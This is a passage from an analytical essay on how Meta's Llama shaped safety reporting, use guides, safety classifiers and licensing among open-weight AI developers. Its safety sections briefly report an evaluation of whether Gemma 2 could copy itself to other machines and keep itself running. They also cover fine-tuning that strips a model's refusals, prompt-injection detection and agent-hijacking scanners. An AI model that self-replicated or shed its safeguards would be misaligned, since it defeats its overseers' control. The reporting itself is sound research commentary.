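Arthur Mensch, one of Mistral's founders, defended the decision at a conference in October 2023. Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) reports Mensch's view that a language model is a tool, like a programming language, which people can also use to write malware. Mensch argued that the best way to make it safe is to build a model that can answer anything and then instruct it on what to refuse. That makes the company behind the finished application responsible for distributing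 it safely. But Mensch accepted that model developers should give application makers the tools to add guardrails.

A children's tutor and a tool for crime novelists need different limits, and a developer who trains refusals into the model imposes the same ones on both. Llama 2's refusals of harmless requests were a real drawback. Mistral AI illustrated this by asking Llama 2 and its own model how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program. Llama 2 refused on the grounds that it would be unethical to harm processes, while Mistral's model gave the command. However, both models answered correctly when Mistral switched off their safety prompts, so the example is better evidence of a problem with Llama 2's prompt than with its safety training.

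Mensch's argument works less well for people who want to cause harm. They don't need an application maker, since they can run the model themselves and leave out the safety prompt. They could also retrain Llama 2 to stop refusing, but that takes more effort and some skill. If application makers are responsible for safety, they need even more to know what the model will do without guardrails. Mensch's position is a reason to do less safety training, but hardly a reason to publish fewer tests.

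Mistral's paper on the model came out later that month with about a page on guardrails. It includes an optional safety prompt, "similar to the work done with Llama 2". With this prompt, the model refused all 175 unsafe requests in Mistral's test. Mistral did not report how many the model refused without the prompt, which is what Röttger had wanted to know. The prompt lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, from 6.84 to 6.58, while Llama 2's prompt lowered it to 6.38.

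Mistral also showed that the model could sort prompts and answers into acceptable ones and three unacceptable categories. The categories are very close to the ones Meta used for its hostile prompts:

| Llama 2 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|
| "illicit and criminal activities", such as terrorism, theft and human trafficking | "Illegal activities", such as terrorism, child abuse or fraud |
| "hateful and harmful activities", such as self-harm and discrimination | "Hateful, harassing or violent content", such as discrimination and self-harm |
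| "unqualified advice", such as medical, financial and legal advice | "Unqualified advice", for instance in legal, medical or financial domains |

The Mistral and Llama 2 papers list their categories of harmful content in the same order, and both use the unusual name "unqualified advice" for one of them. Marie-Anne Lachaux and Thibaut Lavril co-wrote both papers, which would easily explain the resemblance. Mistral seems to have taken its idea of what counts as harmful from Llama 2, even though it rejected Meta's decision to train the model accordingly.

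By October 2026 Mistral had moved some way from Mensch's position, since it promised to strengthen Mistral Large 4's own safeguards.

### Google's tests and the "negligible effect" argument

Google relied mainly on its own earlier work. It trained Gemma to follow the same safety policies as Gemini, its closed model, and it took the dangerous-capability tests for Gemma 2 from research at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. It also measured how often the first three Gemma generations reproduced their training data, a topic that Llama 2's safety section does not cover.

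Meta's licence may have limited Llama 2's influence on safety testing. Google said that "restrictive licensing" had prevented it from running any evaluations on Llama 2, so it compared the first Gemma models with one of Mistral's. The most likely reason is the licence's threshold of 700 million users, which Google far exceeds. On about 400 prompts testing basic safety, human raters preferred the 7-billion-parameter Gemma to Mistral's model 63.5% of the time, counting ties as half.

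Google published the most about dangerous capabilities with Gemma 2, far more than Meta had disclosed for Llama 2. The 27-billion-parameter version solved 34 of 76 fairly easy hacking challenges, compared with 62 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemma 2 also solved one of 13 harder challenges written by Google and none of 13 based on a professional training site. Google also tested whether Gemma 2 could copy itself to other machines and obtain the resources to keep running. The model completed none of the ten tasks, but it did complete 22 of the 45 steps. In a persuasion study, it convinced 34% of volunteers to click a suspicious link.

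Google then disclosed less about Gemma 3. It reported, without giving figures, that the model rarely broke its safety policies and knew little about biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Google explained that thorough tests of a more capable model often give enough assurance about weaker ones. This is reasonable if the stronger model is similar and its results are public, but readers still have to trust Google's judgement about which model is riskier.

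Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives no violation rates or results for dangerous capabilities. It describes "major improvements" in every category of content safety and "minimal policy violations", and cites the company's framework for severe risks. The model card, *Gemma 4 31B*, makes the same claims, also without figures. According to both, Gemma 4 went through the same safety evaluations as Gemini.

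Outside researchers have partly filled this gap. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), which used an automated search for successful attacks, found that Gemma 3 was easier to break than Gemma 2, and that Gemma 4 was harder to break than either. This supports Google's claim about Gemma 4, but readers could not have told from Google's description of Gemma 3 that its safety might have got worse.

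Google argued that releasing each of the first three Gemma generations would have a "negligible effect" on overall risk because more capable systems were already available. For Gemma 2 and 3, it referred specifically to larger and more powerful open models. This argument is about marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do. Someone who can download a stronger model gains little from a weaker one. Gemma 2's poor results on the harder hacking challenges fit this reasoning.

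I think the argument is weaker than it looks. Google designed Gemma to run on ordinary hardware, and many people who can run a 27-billion-parameter model cannot run one ten times the size, so a larger open model isn't a real alternative for them. A good small model is also easier to run in private, where no hosting company can notice what it is doing.

When Gemma 2 came out, it wasn't obvious that more powerful open models existed, either. Only four open models ranked above the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on the chat leaderboard Google published with its results, and all four came out after Gemma 2's first release in late June 2024. The leaderboard ranks models by which answers people prefer, so it is a poor measure of danger, because a model can be better at hacking without giving answers people like more. Still, to support its claim, Google would have needed to name the models it had in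 mind and compare their dangerous capabilities with Gemma's.

The more serious problem is that every developer can use the same argument. If Google relies on the existence of Llama, and the next company relies on Gemma, each release may add very little risk while the total keeps growing. The argument also depends on someone having checked that the stronger models were safe to release. To the extent that Google had Llama in mind, Meta's influence was quite different from what Meta hoped for, because its releases gave Google a reason to worry less about Google's own.

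Google dropped the sentence for Gemma 4 without explanation. It may have become harder to defend, since Google DeepMind now advertises that the 31-billion-parameter version rivals much larger open models and shows it above a 397-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model on its leaderboard. But several larger open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, still rank higher, so Google could have made the same argument again.

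### DeepSeek and Alibaba

The safety section of DeepSeek's first language model paper, from January 2024, resembles Meta's in some ways. DeepSeek had 20 experts draw up categories of unsafe content and test the model on 2,400 questions. It reported a score of 97.8 on Do-Not-Answer, a public set of questions that a model should refuse, slightly above its figures for ChatGPT and GPT-4. It reported no tests for dangerous capabilities.

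The Llama 2 and DeepSeek papers are most alike in their paragraphs on the models' limits. Meta lists three limitations that Llama 2-Chat shares with other language models: its knowledge stops at the end of training, it may give non-factual output such as unqualified advice, and it tends to hallucinate. DeepSeek lists the same three in the same order, in slightly different words. Both companies then describe gaps in the languages their first version covers, and advise caution because performance in other languages is fragile ("delicate" in DeepSeek's paper). Many developers would mention hallucinations, but they would be unlikely to arrive at this sequence independently. Although DeepSeek took its licence from Stable Diffusion, its researchers had almost certainly read the Llama 2 paper closely.

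DeepSeek dropped the practice in January 2025, when it published its R1 paper without a safety evaluation, even though R1 was far more capable than the earlier model. A revised version appeared in the journal *Nature* that September with a long safety assessment. DeepSeek rated R1's safety as moderate on its own, about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and as better with a separate system for filtering risky conversations. It acknowledged that attackers could get dangerous plans out of the model, and that people could remove a public model's safeguards by training it further.

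*Nature* reported that DeepSeek had added details on safety in response to the journal's reviewers. The reviewers could ask for changes before publication, which neither Meta nor the people who download models can do. Peer review is therefore a more direct explanation for the added details than Llama 2, though Llama 2 may have influenced what researchers consider a proper safety section.

Alibaba has been just as inconsistent. Its first Qwen report, from September 2023, mentions training examples about violence, bias and pornography but has no safety results. The Qwen2 report of July 2024 compares how often Qwen2, GPT-4 and a Mistral model gave harmful answers in several languages, in four categories including fraud and privacy. The Qwen3 report of May 2025 has no safety section. Alibaba probably did not feel bound to publish safety results, since it stopped after Qwen2 even as its models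 were becoming more capable and more popular.

### OpenAI's test of the worst case

Most of the tests described so far measure a model as its developer releases it. With open weights, the results can be misleading because users can train the model to stop refusing. A low violation rate is then evidence of little beyond how the model behaves for users who leave its refusals intact.

OpenAI addressed this problem in August 2025 when it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. It trained the larger model as a well-equipped attacker might, to stop refusing requests and to perform as well as possible in biology and hacking. It then compared the result with its closed model o3 and with other companies' open models. The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its threshold for high risk. In biology it did somewhat better than existing open models,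 but OpenAI judged that it added little to what those models could already do.

The reasoning is similar to Google's argument for Gemma, but OpenAI had measured the difference it claimed and asked outside experts to review its method. Attackers may still find better training methods than the test used, and by then OpenAI can no longer withdraw the weights. Comparing each release with existing open models also allows the acceptable level of risk to rise whenever someone else releases a stronger model.

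For severe risks, this is a better test than anything in the Llama 2 paper, but it doesn't seem to have become standard practice. A year later, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposed a safety card on which developers would tick a box if they had confirmed by testing that fine-tuning could bypass the safeguards, and report how much effort this takes. The proposal would be less necessary if developers already published this information, and even on the proposed card, the section for numerical evidence is optional.

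Google reported no retraining test for Gemma 4. It ran its safety tests without filters, which removes the screening around a model but leaves its trained refusals in place.

Meta's risk thresholds for Muse Spark Open and DeepSeek's December 2026 policy both treat releasing weights as a decision that needs its own assessment. This is closer to OpenAI's approach than to the Llama 2 safety section, which dealt mostly with offensive or illegal answers from the model as released. Meta and DeepSeek were not necessarily following OpenAI, however.

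### Meta's own later reports

Meta's July 2024 paper on Llama 3 is stronger on dangerous capabilities than its Llama 2 paper from a year earlier, which was weakest on that item. The improvement comes from figures on violations and false refusals, and from studies of whether the model gives people more help than they could get from the internet alone. In one study, 62 volunteers from inside the company attempted simulated cyberattacks with and without the model. In another, pairs of participants planned fictitious biological or chemical attacks. Meta found no significant benefit from the model in either study.

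When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it published a model card and a blog post but no full technical report. The card lists weapons, child safety and cyberattacks as areas of special attention but gives no results for them. Other developers therefore had less to copy from Meta in 2025 than in 2023.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, shows a similar decline. It scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, including training data, computing power, risks and use. In the first edition, published in October 2023, Llama 2 scored highest, with 54. In the December 2025 edition, the average company scored 40, down from 58 the year before. Meta's score had roughly halved, and Mistral's had fallen further. The researchers had revised their questions between editions, so the scores are not strictly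 comparable, but the missing Llama 4 report would have lowered Meta's score under either version.

The highest score in 2025 was 95, for IBM, which also releases open-weight models.

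## Responsible use guides and safety classifiers

Along with its safety tests, Meta advised companies building on Llama 2 on setting limits for their own products. In December 2023 it added Llama Guard, a free classifier that labels what users send to a model and what the model sends back.

Meta's influence is easier to trace in safety classifiers than in licences, because researchers who publish a classifier usually name the earlier ones they tested it against, while lawyers drafting a licence don't name earlier licences.

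### The advice of July 2023

Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2023) divides the work of building a product into four stages:

1. Decide what the product is for and whom it could harm. Meta suggests an internal risk assessment, which might include interviews with likely users.
2. Fine-tune the model for that purpose. The developer writes a content policy setting out what the product may produce, prepares training examples, trains the model on them and tests the result. Meta recommends red teams with varied backgrounds and subject experts to judge the answers.
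3. Filter inputs and outputs. A blocklist of words is easy to make but can block too much, since a term that is sexually suggestive in one conversation may be ordinary in a medical one. A classifier that judges meaning works better but is harder to build.
4. Be open with users. Developers should never imply that a chatbot is human. They should warn people about its limits and give them a way to report bad answers.

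Meta's responsible use guide is only advice and has no pass mark for any stage, so a developer could follow every recommendation and still not know how many failures are too many.

Meta offered little of its own for filtering. It referred developers to Microsoft's content filter, a public list of offensive words and a classifier for sensitive topics from an older research project on chatbots. A small company that wanted a good filter for a chatbot on its own servers would have had to build most of it.

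Such advice was not new either. In June 2022 Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, which all sold access to closed models, published joint recommendations for deploying language models. Meta wrote for people who would run the model themselves and needed more detail because nobody else would filter anything for them.

### From responsible use guide to developer use guide

Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024), the edition for Llama 3.1, keeps the four stages and much of the text. It renames the middle two stages "model-level alignment" and "system-level alignment". By then Meta had tools to recommend for the system level. Llama Guard 3 checks for harmful content, Code Shield for insecure code, and Prompt Guard for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into text that the model will read. Meta also added chapters on models that use outside tools, work in several languages or write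 code.

This edition discusses the drawbacks of filtering more openly. A model that is stricter about scams will also refuse more people who ask how to protect themselves from identity theft, a trade-off Meta thinks developers probably can't avoid. Meta describes Llama as part of a system that "puts the developer in the driver seat". This is close to Mensch's view that application makers are responsible for safety, although Meta also trained its chat models to refuse some requests.

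In September 2024, Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024) for Llama 3.2 warned that the smallest new models would not suit every use. With Llama 4, Meta renamed the document the Developer Use Guide and added advice on reasoning and on agents, which carry out tasks with other software. The web page is still titled *Responsible Use Guide*, and in August 2026 Meta was still sending Llama users to the guide from its FAQ.

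Few companies announce that they have followed a rival's guide, so the influence of Meta's guide is hard to measure. The best-documented user may be Meta itself, which reports following the guide's main steps when it built its assistant, Meta AI.

### Google's toolkit and the other developers' advice

Google released its Responsible Generative AI Toolkit with the first Gemma models in February 2024, seven months after Meta's guide. It covers similar topics, including content policies, tuning, testing and filters.

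Much of the toolkit's content was Google's own and older than Llama 2. It included a method for training a safety classifier from a few examples, which Google researchers had described in February 2023. It also included the Learning Interpretability Tool, a program for examining a model's behaviour that Google had released in 2020. Google had been advising designers of AI products since 2019, when it published its *People + AI Guidebook*.

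Meta's release may still have persuaded Google that an open model should come with such a guide. The timing fits, but Google was also starting to release models that outsiders would run without its filters, which was reason enough to tell them how to build filters themselves.

The other three developers offer less. Mistral's documentation shows how to switch on the optional safety prompt and use the company's own moderation service. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of the most popular open-weight developers, explain how to run their models but have apparently published no comparable guide to building a safe product. Hardly anyone seems to have complained about this, which suggests that a responsible use guide is not a norm for open-weight developers.

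### How Llama Guard works

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, cited the guide's advice on filtering as a reason for building their classifier. They took the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and trained it further to do one job, which is to read a conversation and label it. Each request to Llama Guard has four parts:

1. The task, which is to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's.
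2. A numbered list of hazard categories, with a description of what is and isn't acceptable in each. The original six were violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning.
3. The conversation.
4. The format for the reply.

Llama Guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe". If the verdict is "unsafe", it adds a second line listing the codes of the categories violated.

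In the researchers' example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. Llama Guard outputs "safe" when its task is to judge the user, because the question is innocent, but "unsafe" and "O3", the code for criminal planning, when its task is to judge the assistant. Llama Guard only applies the label, and the product's own software handles the response, for example by replacing the answer with an apology.

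Developers can also use a score instead of a yes or no. Like other language models, Llama Guard gives each possible next word a probability, so the probability that its first word is "unsafe" can serve as the score. If that probability is 0.4, a site for novelists might show the answer, while a homework site might block it.

Developers can change Llama Guard's categories without retraining the model because the categories are part of the request. A shop that sells wine could take alcohol out of the description of controlled substances. To teach Llama Guard to follow whatever list it receives, the researchers sometimes deleted the category that a training example violated and changed the example's label to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers so that the model could not memorise which number went with which hazard.

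To create training data, the researchers took opening prompts from a dataset published by Anthropic, generated answers with a Llama model, and had Meta's in-house red team label the results. This produced a modest 13,997 labelled pairs, three-quarters of which were used for training. Only 89 of the prompts concerned self-harm and 166 concerned weapons.

### The original tests

Inan and colleagues compared Llama Guard with two older tools, OpenAI's moderation service and Google's Perspective, by the area under each tool's precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe items that the tool flags. A stricter setting catches more unsafe text but also flags more harmless text, so the curve plots precision against recall at every setting, and a perfect tool would score 1.

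| Test set | Llama Guard | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's own, prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's own, answers | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's own, prompts | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat, prompts | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard's large lead on Meta's test set is weak evidence that it is the better classifier, because Meta had trained it on examples from the same collection, with the same categories, while the other tools followed different rules. OpenAI's service, for example, had no category for illegal weapons and scored 0.035 on those prompts. On OpenAI's own test set, OpenAI's service scored slightly higher than Llama Guard until the researchers added a few examples of each category to Llama Guard's instructions, which raised Llama Guard's score to 0.872.

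ToxicChat is the fairest of these tests because it draws on real conversations with chatbots and none of the tools had been trained on it. Llama Guard led by a small margin on this test, and no tool did well.

Safety classifiers such as Perspective (2017) and OpenAI's moderation service (2022) came before Meta's. Both run on the provider's servers, so developers have to send their users' text to another company and accept its categories. Inan and colleagues claimed that Meta's classifier, Llama Guard, was the first to treat judging users' messages and judging the assistant's replies as separate tasks. Anyone could also download it, edit its rules and retrain it. Meta's contribution was therefore an adjustable chatbot filter that developers could run themselves, as they could Llama 2.

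### Later versions and the other Llama tools

Llama Guard 2 followed in April 2024 and Llama Guard 3, which supports more languages, in July 2024. Meta (2025) released Llama Guard 4, a single model for both text and images, on 29 April 2025. It has 12 billion parameters and 14 hazard categories, which now include defamation, privacy, intellectual property and false information about elections.

NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview* reproduces Meta's results for model-generated answers. The false alarm rate is the share of safe answers that Llama Guard 4 flags as unsafe.

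| Type of conversation | Unsafe answers caught | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| English text | 69% | 11% |
| Text in seven other languages | 43% | 3% |
| One image | 41% | 9% |
| Several images | 61% | 9% |

If a product gave 1,000 answers in English and 50 were unsafe, Llama Guard 4 would catch about 35 of the 50 at these rates. It would also flag about 105 of the 950 safe answers, so three-quarters of its warnings would be false. Real rates depend on the product and the threshold its developer chooses, but a company that relied on this filter alone would be taking a considerable risk. The result for other languages is worse, and Meta had told developers in 2023 that their filters should cover every language used where they sell the product.

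According to NVIDIA, Meta found in some internal tests that filtering prompts prevented more violations than filtering answers but also led to more refusals. Filtering answers gives the model a chance to respond sensibly to a bad request. Meta advises developers who need reliable judgements on defamation, copyright or elections to use more complex systems, because a classifier may lack up-to-date facts.

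Meta has built a larger set of tools around Llama Guard. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documents its newer detector for prompt injection. LlamaFirewall, which Meta uses in its own products, combines several scanners, including an experimental one that checks an agent's reasoning for signs that an attacker has diverted it from its task. Meta's *Llama Protections* also presents CyberSecEval, a series of tests that check whether a model writes insecure code, helps attackers or can repair security flaws. There, Meta tells developers that no single guardrail detects every risk and that they should combine these tools with others.

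### Rival classifiers

Google released an open classifier seven months after Meta did. *ShieldGemma* (2024) describes models of three sizes, built on Gemma 2, that check prompts and answers for four kinds of harm. Mistral, Alibaba and OpenAI released their own tools over the next fifteen months.

| Tool | Date | Hazard categories | Form of release | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | August 2022 | Eleven by late 2023 | Online service | OpenAI's terms |
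| Llama Guard | December 2023 | Six | Weights | Llama 2 licence |
| ShieldGemma | July 2024 | Four | Weights | Gemma terms |
| Mistral moderation | November 2024 | Nine | Online service | Mistral's terms |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Spring 2025 | Three, for images | Weights | Gemma terms |
| Llama Guard 4 | April 2025 | Fourteen | Weights | Llama 4 licence |
| Qwen3Guard | September 2025 | Nine | Weights | Apache 2.0 |
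| gpt-oss-safeguard | October 2025 | Written by the developer | Weights | Apache 2.0 |

Google compared its ShieldGemma classifier with Llama Guard and reported that ShieldGemma scored 10.8% higher on public tests, using the same precision-recall measure as Meta. Alibaba's researchers likewise compared Qwen3Guard with Llama Guard 3 and 4 and with ShieldGemma. These comparisons show that both companies knew Meta's work and expected their readers to know it too, but not that either company built a classifier because Meta had.

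Mistral's tool, like OpenAI's, is an online service. Developers send text to Mistral and get back a score for each category, but they cannot download the classifier. This suits a company that earns money from online services, but it is little use to someone who runs a Mistral model offline for privacy. When Mistral announced the service, it mentioned growing enthusiasm in the industry for moderation tools based on language models. It named none, but Llama Guard was probably one of those it had in mind.

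Alibaba's Qwen3Guard went beyond Llama Guard in two ways. It has a third label, "controversial", for text that some products would allow and others would not. One version also checks an answer while the model is still writing it, so a product can stop a dangerous answer partway through.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard uses a policy that the developer writes in ordinary language instead of fixed categories. The model reasons about whether the text breaks the policy before giving a verdict. This takes the idea of an adjustable list much further, but OpenAI described the model as an open version of a tool it already used internally, so the idea may not have come from Meta.

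DeepSeek has no comparable product. Its revised R1 paper of September 2025 describes the filter around its own online service. The service compares the conversation with a list of keywords. If anything matches, it sends the conversation to another DeepSeek model with instructions to assess it against a set of safety rules. DeepSeek published those instructions, so other developers could build something similar, but they would have to assemble the rest of the filter themselves.

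### Where the hazard categories came from

Google's safety categories do not resemble Llama Guard's original six, which suggests that Google did not copy Llama Guard closely. ShieldGemma covers sexually explicit content, dangerous content, harassment and hate speech, the same four harms that customers of Google's Gemini service could already filter. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) extends the approach to images with a shorter list of categories.

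The nine categories in Mistral's moderation service include health, financial and legal advice, which the first Llama Guard did not cover. Mistral's announcement of the service used the phrase "unqualified advice", which also appears in the Llama 2 paper and Mistral's first paper. Mistral therefore probably drew more on the Llama 2 paper than on Llama Guard for its list.

Alibaba's case is more complicated because Meta changed its own list. Starting with Llama Guard 2, Meta based its categories on those of MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops standard tests for AI. Meta's *Developer use guide resources* recommends the consortium's thirteen hazards as a starting point for a content policy. Llama Guard 4 uses all thirteen and adds one of Meta's own, the abuse of tools that run code.

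Qwen3Guard's list of categories includes "Violent", "Non-violent Illegal Acts" and "Suicide & Self-Harm", which are close to three MLCommons headings. Alibaba could have taken them from MLCommons, from Llama Guard or from the many datasets that use similar terms. Qwen3Guard also has a category for politically sensitive topics, which fits Chinese regulation much better than it fits Meta's or MLCommons's lists, since neither has such a category.

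*Libra* (2025), another Chinese-language classifier, has rules on familiar subjects such as privacy, self-harm and crime. But one of its rules requires a chatbot to stay neutral in moral debates, which would be out of place in any version of Llama Guard. *Libra* cites Google's ShieldGemma, so by 2025 new developers had more than one open classifier to learn from.

Meta belonged to the MLCommons working group on AI safety, which used Llama Guard to grade models' answers in the trial version of its benchmark in April 2024. Meta therefore influenced the standard both as a member and as a supplier of the tool. But once Meta had adopted the consortium's list of categories, a rival's use of the same categories was no longer good evidence that the rival had copied Meta.

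### Accuracy in independent tests

Most published comparisons of safety classifiers come from the developers, whose own classifiers usually score best. Meta declined to compare Llama Guard 4 with competitors, saying that each classifier follows a different policy. The objection is fair because a classifier that permits content about alcohol will look inaccurate on a test that forbids it, but it leaves buyers with little information for choosing between classifiers.

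*GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024) is a more neutral comparison, by researchers at the European Commission's research centre. It tested then-recent classifiers on 40 datasets. A general-purpose chat model of similar size, with no special training, did about as well as the specialised classifiers. Developers could therefore get much of the benefit of Llama Guard by giving an ordinary model a list of rules, which is roughly what DeepSeek does. The study predates Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, so it doesn't show which tool is best now.

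### Publishing a classifier and getting people to use it

Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, is separate from the Llama models. Developers have to download, install and run it themselves, which takes extra computing power and adds a delay. For Llama 3.1, Meta also published example software with a default safety setup, but developers could change it or leave it out.

There is good evidence that Llama Guard is easy to get. Cloudflare's *llama-guard-3-8b* describes a version developers can use through Cloudflare's service, and NVIDIA hosts Llama Guard 4. Meta lists Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Databricks among its partners on Llama Protections, though a partner may do no more than distribute Llama.

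It is unknown how many products run a safety classifier, because these filters operate inside companies' software, where outsiders can't see them. No Llama licence requires one. As with use restrictions, the people who comply are probably those least likely to cause harm, so publishing classifiers could be a shared practice among developers and still have little effect on the worst uses of open models.

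Meta's licences may also have limited adoption of Llama Guard. The first version came under the Llama 2 licence, whose output clause, read strictly, barred developers from using it to remove harmful examples from another language model's training data. Meta's Llama 4 terms withhold multimodal models from companies based in the EU, including Llama Guard 4, which processes images. Developers can use Qwen3Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard under Apache 2.0 without either restriction.

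Meta's own commitment to the practice looks less certain since it moved on from Llama. Meta strongly recommends adding guardrails in Muse Glimmer's model card on Hugging Face, *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF*, and mentions testing the model together with safeguards that filter prompts and answers. But the released files include no classifier, and the card does not name Llama Guard. The card also has an unfilled placeholder where the link to a usage policy should be. When Meta announced Muse Spark Open in October 2026, it mentioned neither a guide nor a classifier. Developers who follow Meta's advice on Muse Glimmer must find a filter separately, as Llama 2's first users did, though they now have several to choose from.

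## Does Meta define the norms of open AI?

On 23 July 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg published an open letter titled "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". He compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that displaced companies' own closed versions of Unix and became the standard for cloud computing. He predicted that AI would develop the same way and presented Llama 3.1 as a step towards making open-source AI the industry standard. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) described him as one of the last people anyone would have expected to take up this cause.

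Zuckerberg's claim was mainly about technology, that developers would build on Llama because it was good, cheap and easy to adapt. Meta's critics have come closer than Meta has to making the bigger claim that the company also defines how others ought to behave when they release open models. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998, accused Meta of trying to redefine "open source" for its own benefit.

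A persuasive version of the bigger claim needs four premises:

- Llama was the leading open-weight family while developers were still working out how to release such models.
- Other developers adopted Meta's practices.
- They did so because of Meta.
- The influence has lasted.

Linux is a poor precedent for this version of the claim, because it became a standard without its rivals having to copy its terms. Its licence lets anyone, including its largest competitors, run it for any purpose, and other operating systems kept their own licences.

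### Llama's lead in 2023 and 2024

In his letter, Zuckerberg conceded that Llama 2 had only matched an older generation of closed models, but described Llama 3 as competitive with the best. Fortune (2024) called the release of Llama 2 a turning point for Meta and reported that by mid-2024 Llama had mostly caught up with its closed rivals in speed and accuracy. Few companies had released a strong chat model for commercial use before July 2023, so a lawyer at another company who wanted a precedent would very likely have looked at Meta's licence.

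The objection is that Meta arrived after some practices had formed and did not stay ahead for long. BigScience had attached use restrictions to BLOOM in 2022, and within ten weeks of Llama 2's release, Mistral's first model beat the 13-billion-parameter version. Llama's lead helps explain why Alibaba based its licence on Meta's in August 2023, but DeepSeek based its own on Stable Diffusion's two months later. Still, Llama arguably led open chat models from the release of Llama 2 until about the end of 2024.

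### What other developers took from Meta

The best evidence that other developers adopted Meta's practices is the text they copied. Alibaba and Databricks reused Meta's commercial terms, Google's Gemma policy shares an odd phrase with Meta's, and DeepSeek's first paper lists the same limitations as Meta's, in the same order. Several companies also released safety classifiers after Meta released Llama Guard. But each company adopted different practices, and none of the four main rivals adopted them all. Alibaba, Google and DeepSeek also released later models under standard licences with none of the borrowed terms.

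It is hard to show that other developers adopted similar license terms because of Meta. Matching wording can identify the document a drafter used, but the drafter may only have wanted to save a few days' work. Alibaba would have wanted protection from competitors even without Llama 2, and Google already had a list of forbidden uses for its online services. The case for Meta's influence is therefore strongest for particular sentences and much weaker for general practices such as restricting harmful use, which had other sources.

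There is better evidence that Meta shaped expectations about safety reporting, since Paul Röttger publicly criticised Mistral for falling short of Llama 2. But he was one researcher, and the reviewers at *Nature* more directly affected what DeepSeek published.

### The dispute over "open source"

Meta called Llama 2 "open source" from the day it released the model. If Meta had the authority to set norms for open AI, we would expect others to have accepted its use of the term.

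The Open Source Initiative objected almost at once. In *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, it welcomed Meta's decision to make powerful AI easier to get, but said Meta had confused open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". Llama 2's licence fails two of the ten points in the Initiative's definition of open source. Point 5 forbids discrimination against persons or groups, but the user threshold treats very large companies differently. Point 6 forbids discrimination against fields of endeavour, but the acceptable use policy rules out whole fields, such as military work.

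The usual argument for requiring a licence to permit even harmful uses is that criminal law should deal with crimes, while a software licence should make clear that people may use the software. Programmers often combine dozens of components. If each one had its own list of forbidden uses, they would have to check every list, and some rules might be vague or inconsistent.

Others liked the release but objected to the label. The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMa 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog* quotes EleutherAI, a research group that had released its own open language models. EleutherAI applauded Llama 2's licence as the most permissive yet, but accused Meta of spreading misinformation by calling the model open source. The Register's *Metas Llama 2 is not open source* (2023) called this "open source washing" and quoted the investor Erica Brescia, who asked whether Meta and Microsoft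 were deliberately challenging the definition of open source.

The Initiative published a separate definition for AI in October 2024. It requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share an AI system for any purpose. The developer must release the weights, the code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer doesn't have to release the data itself, which some free-software advocates thought too lenient.

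Meta disagreed with the new definition. A spokesperson told The Verge that there was no single definition of open-source AI, and that older definitions did not cover the complexities of current models. Meta had a point, because programmers need source code to change a program, but people can fine-tune a language model without its training data, so it isn't obvious what the model's equivalent of source code should be.

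However, this reply does not answer the objection to Llama's licence. In January 2025 the Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' freedom to control their software, judged that the Llama 3.1 licence was not a free software licence. The first of the four freedoms it defends is the freedom to run a program for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* agreed, and pointed out that this conclusion did not depend on the new AI definition. Even if Meta is right that AI is too complicated for the old definition, a rule against companies with 700 million users is simple enough to judge by it, and would disqualify an ordinary word processor too.

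A participant in the Open Source Initiative's forum later complained about Llama 4, adding that Europeans could not use its multimodal models. Another participant wanted the Initiative to enforce its trademark, but the Initiative has no trademark on the words "open source" themselves. It tried to register them in the 1990s and gave up because they were too descriptive. Like Meta, the Initiative depends on other people accepting its definition.

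Meta kept calling Llama open source despite these complaints and suffered little visible harm. It's FOSS's *OSI Calls Out Meta for its Misleading 'Open Source' AI Models* suggested that the label helped win users. But other developers did not generally use the label for restricted models. Mistral called Codestral "open-weights", and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, credited Moonshot with consistently using "open weight" for a model whose licence has revenue limits.

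Meta has also changed its wording. In October 2026 it described Muse Spark Open as "open-weight" and never called the model open source in the announcement. It even uses "open-weight" for Muse Glimmer, which has a standard open-source licence. Meta gave no reason, so the Initiative's campaign may not have caused the change. But Meta evidently failed to make "open source" the accepted term for models like Llama. Some reporters still use the term loosely, including in China, where they often call models with revenue limits open source.

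### What counts as open source under the EU AI Act

In Europe the open-source label also has legal consequences. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and to give information to companies that build on their models. Article 53 exempts a developer from both duties if it publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, and releases the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training content.

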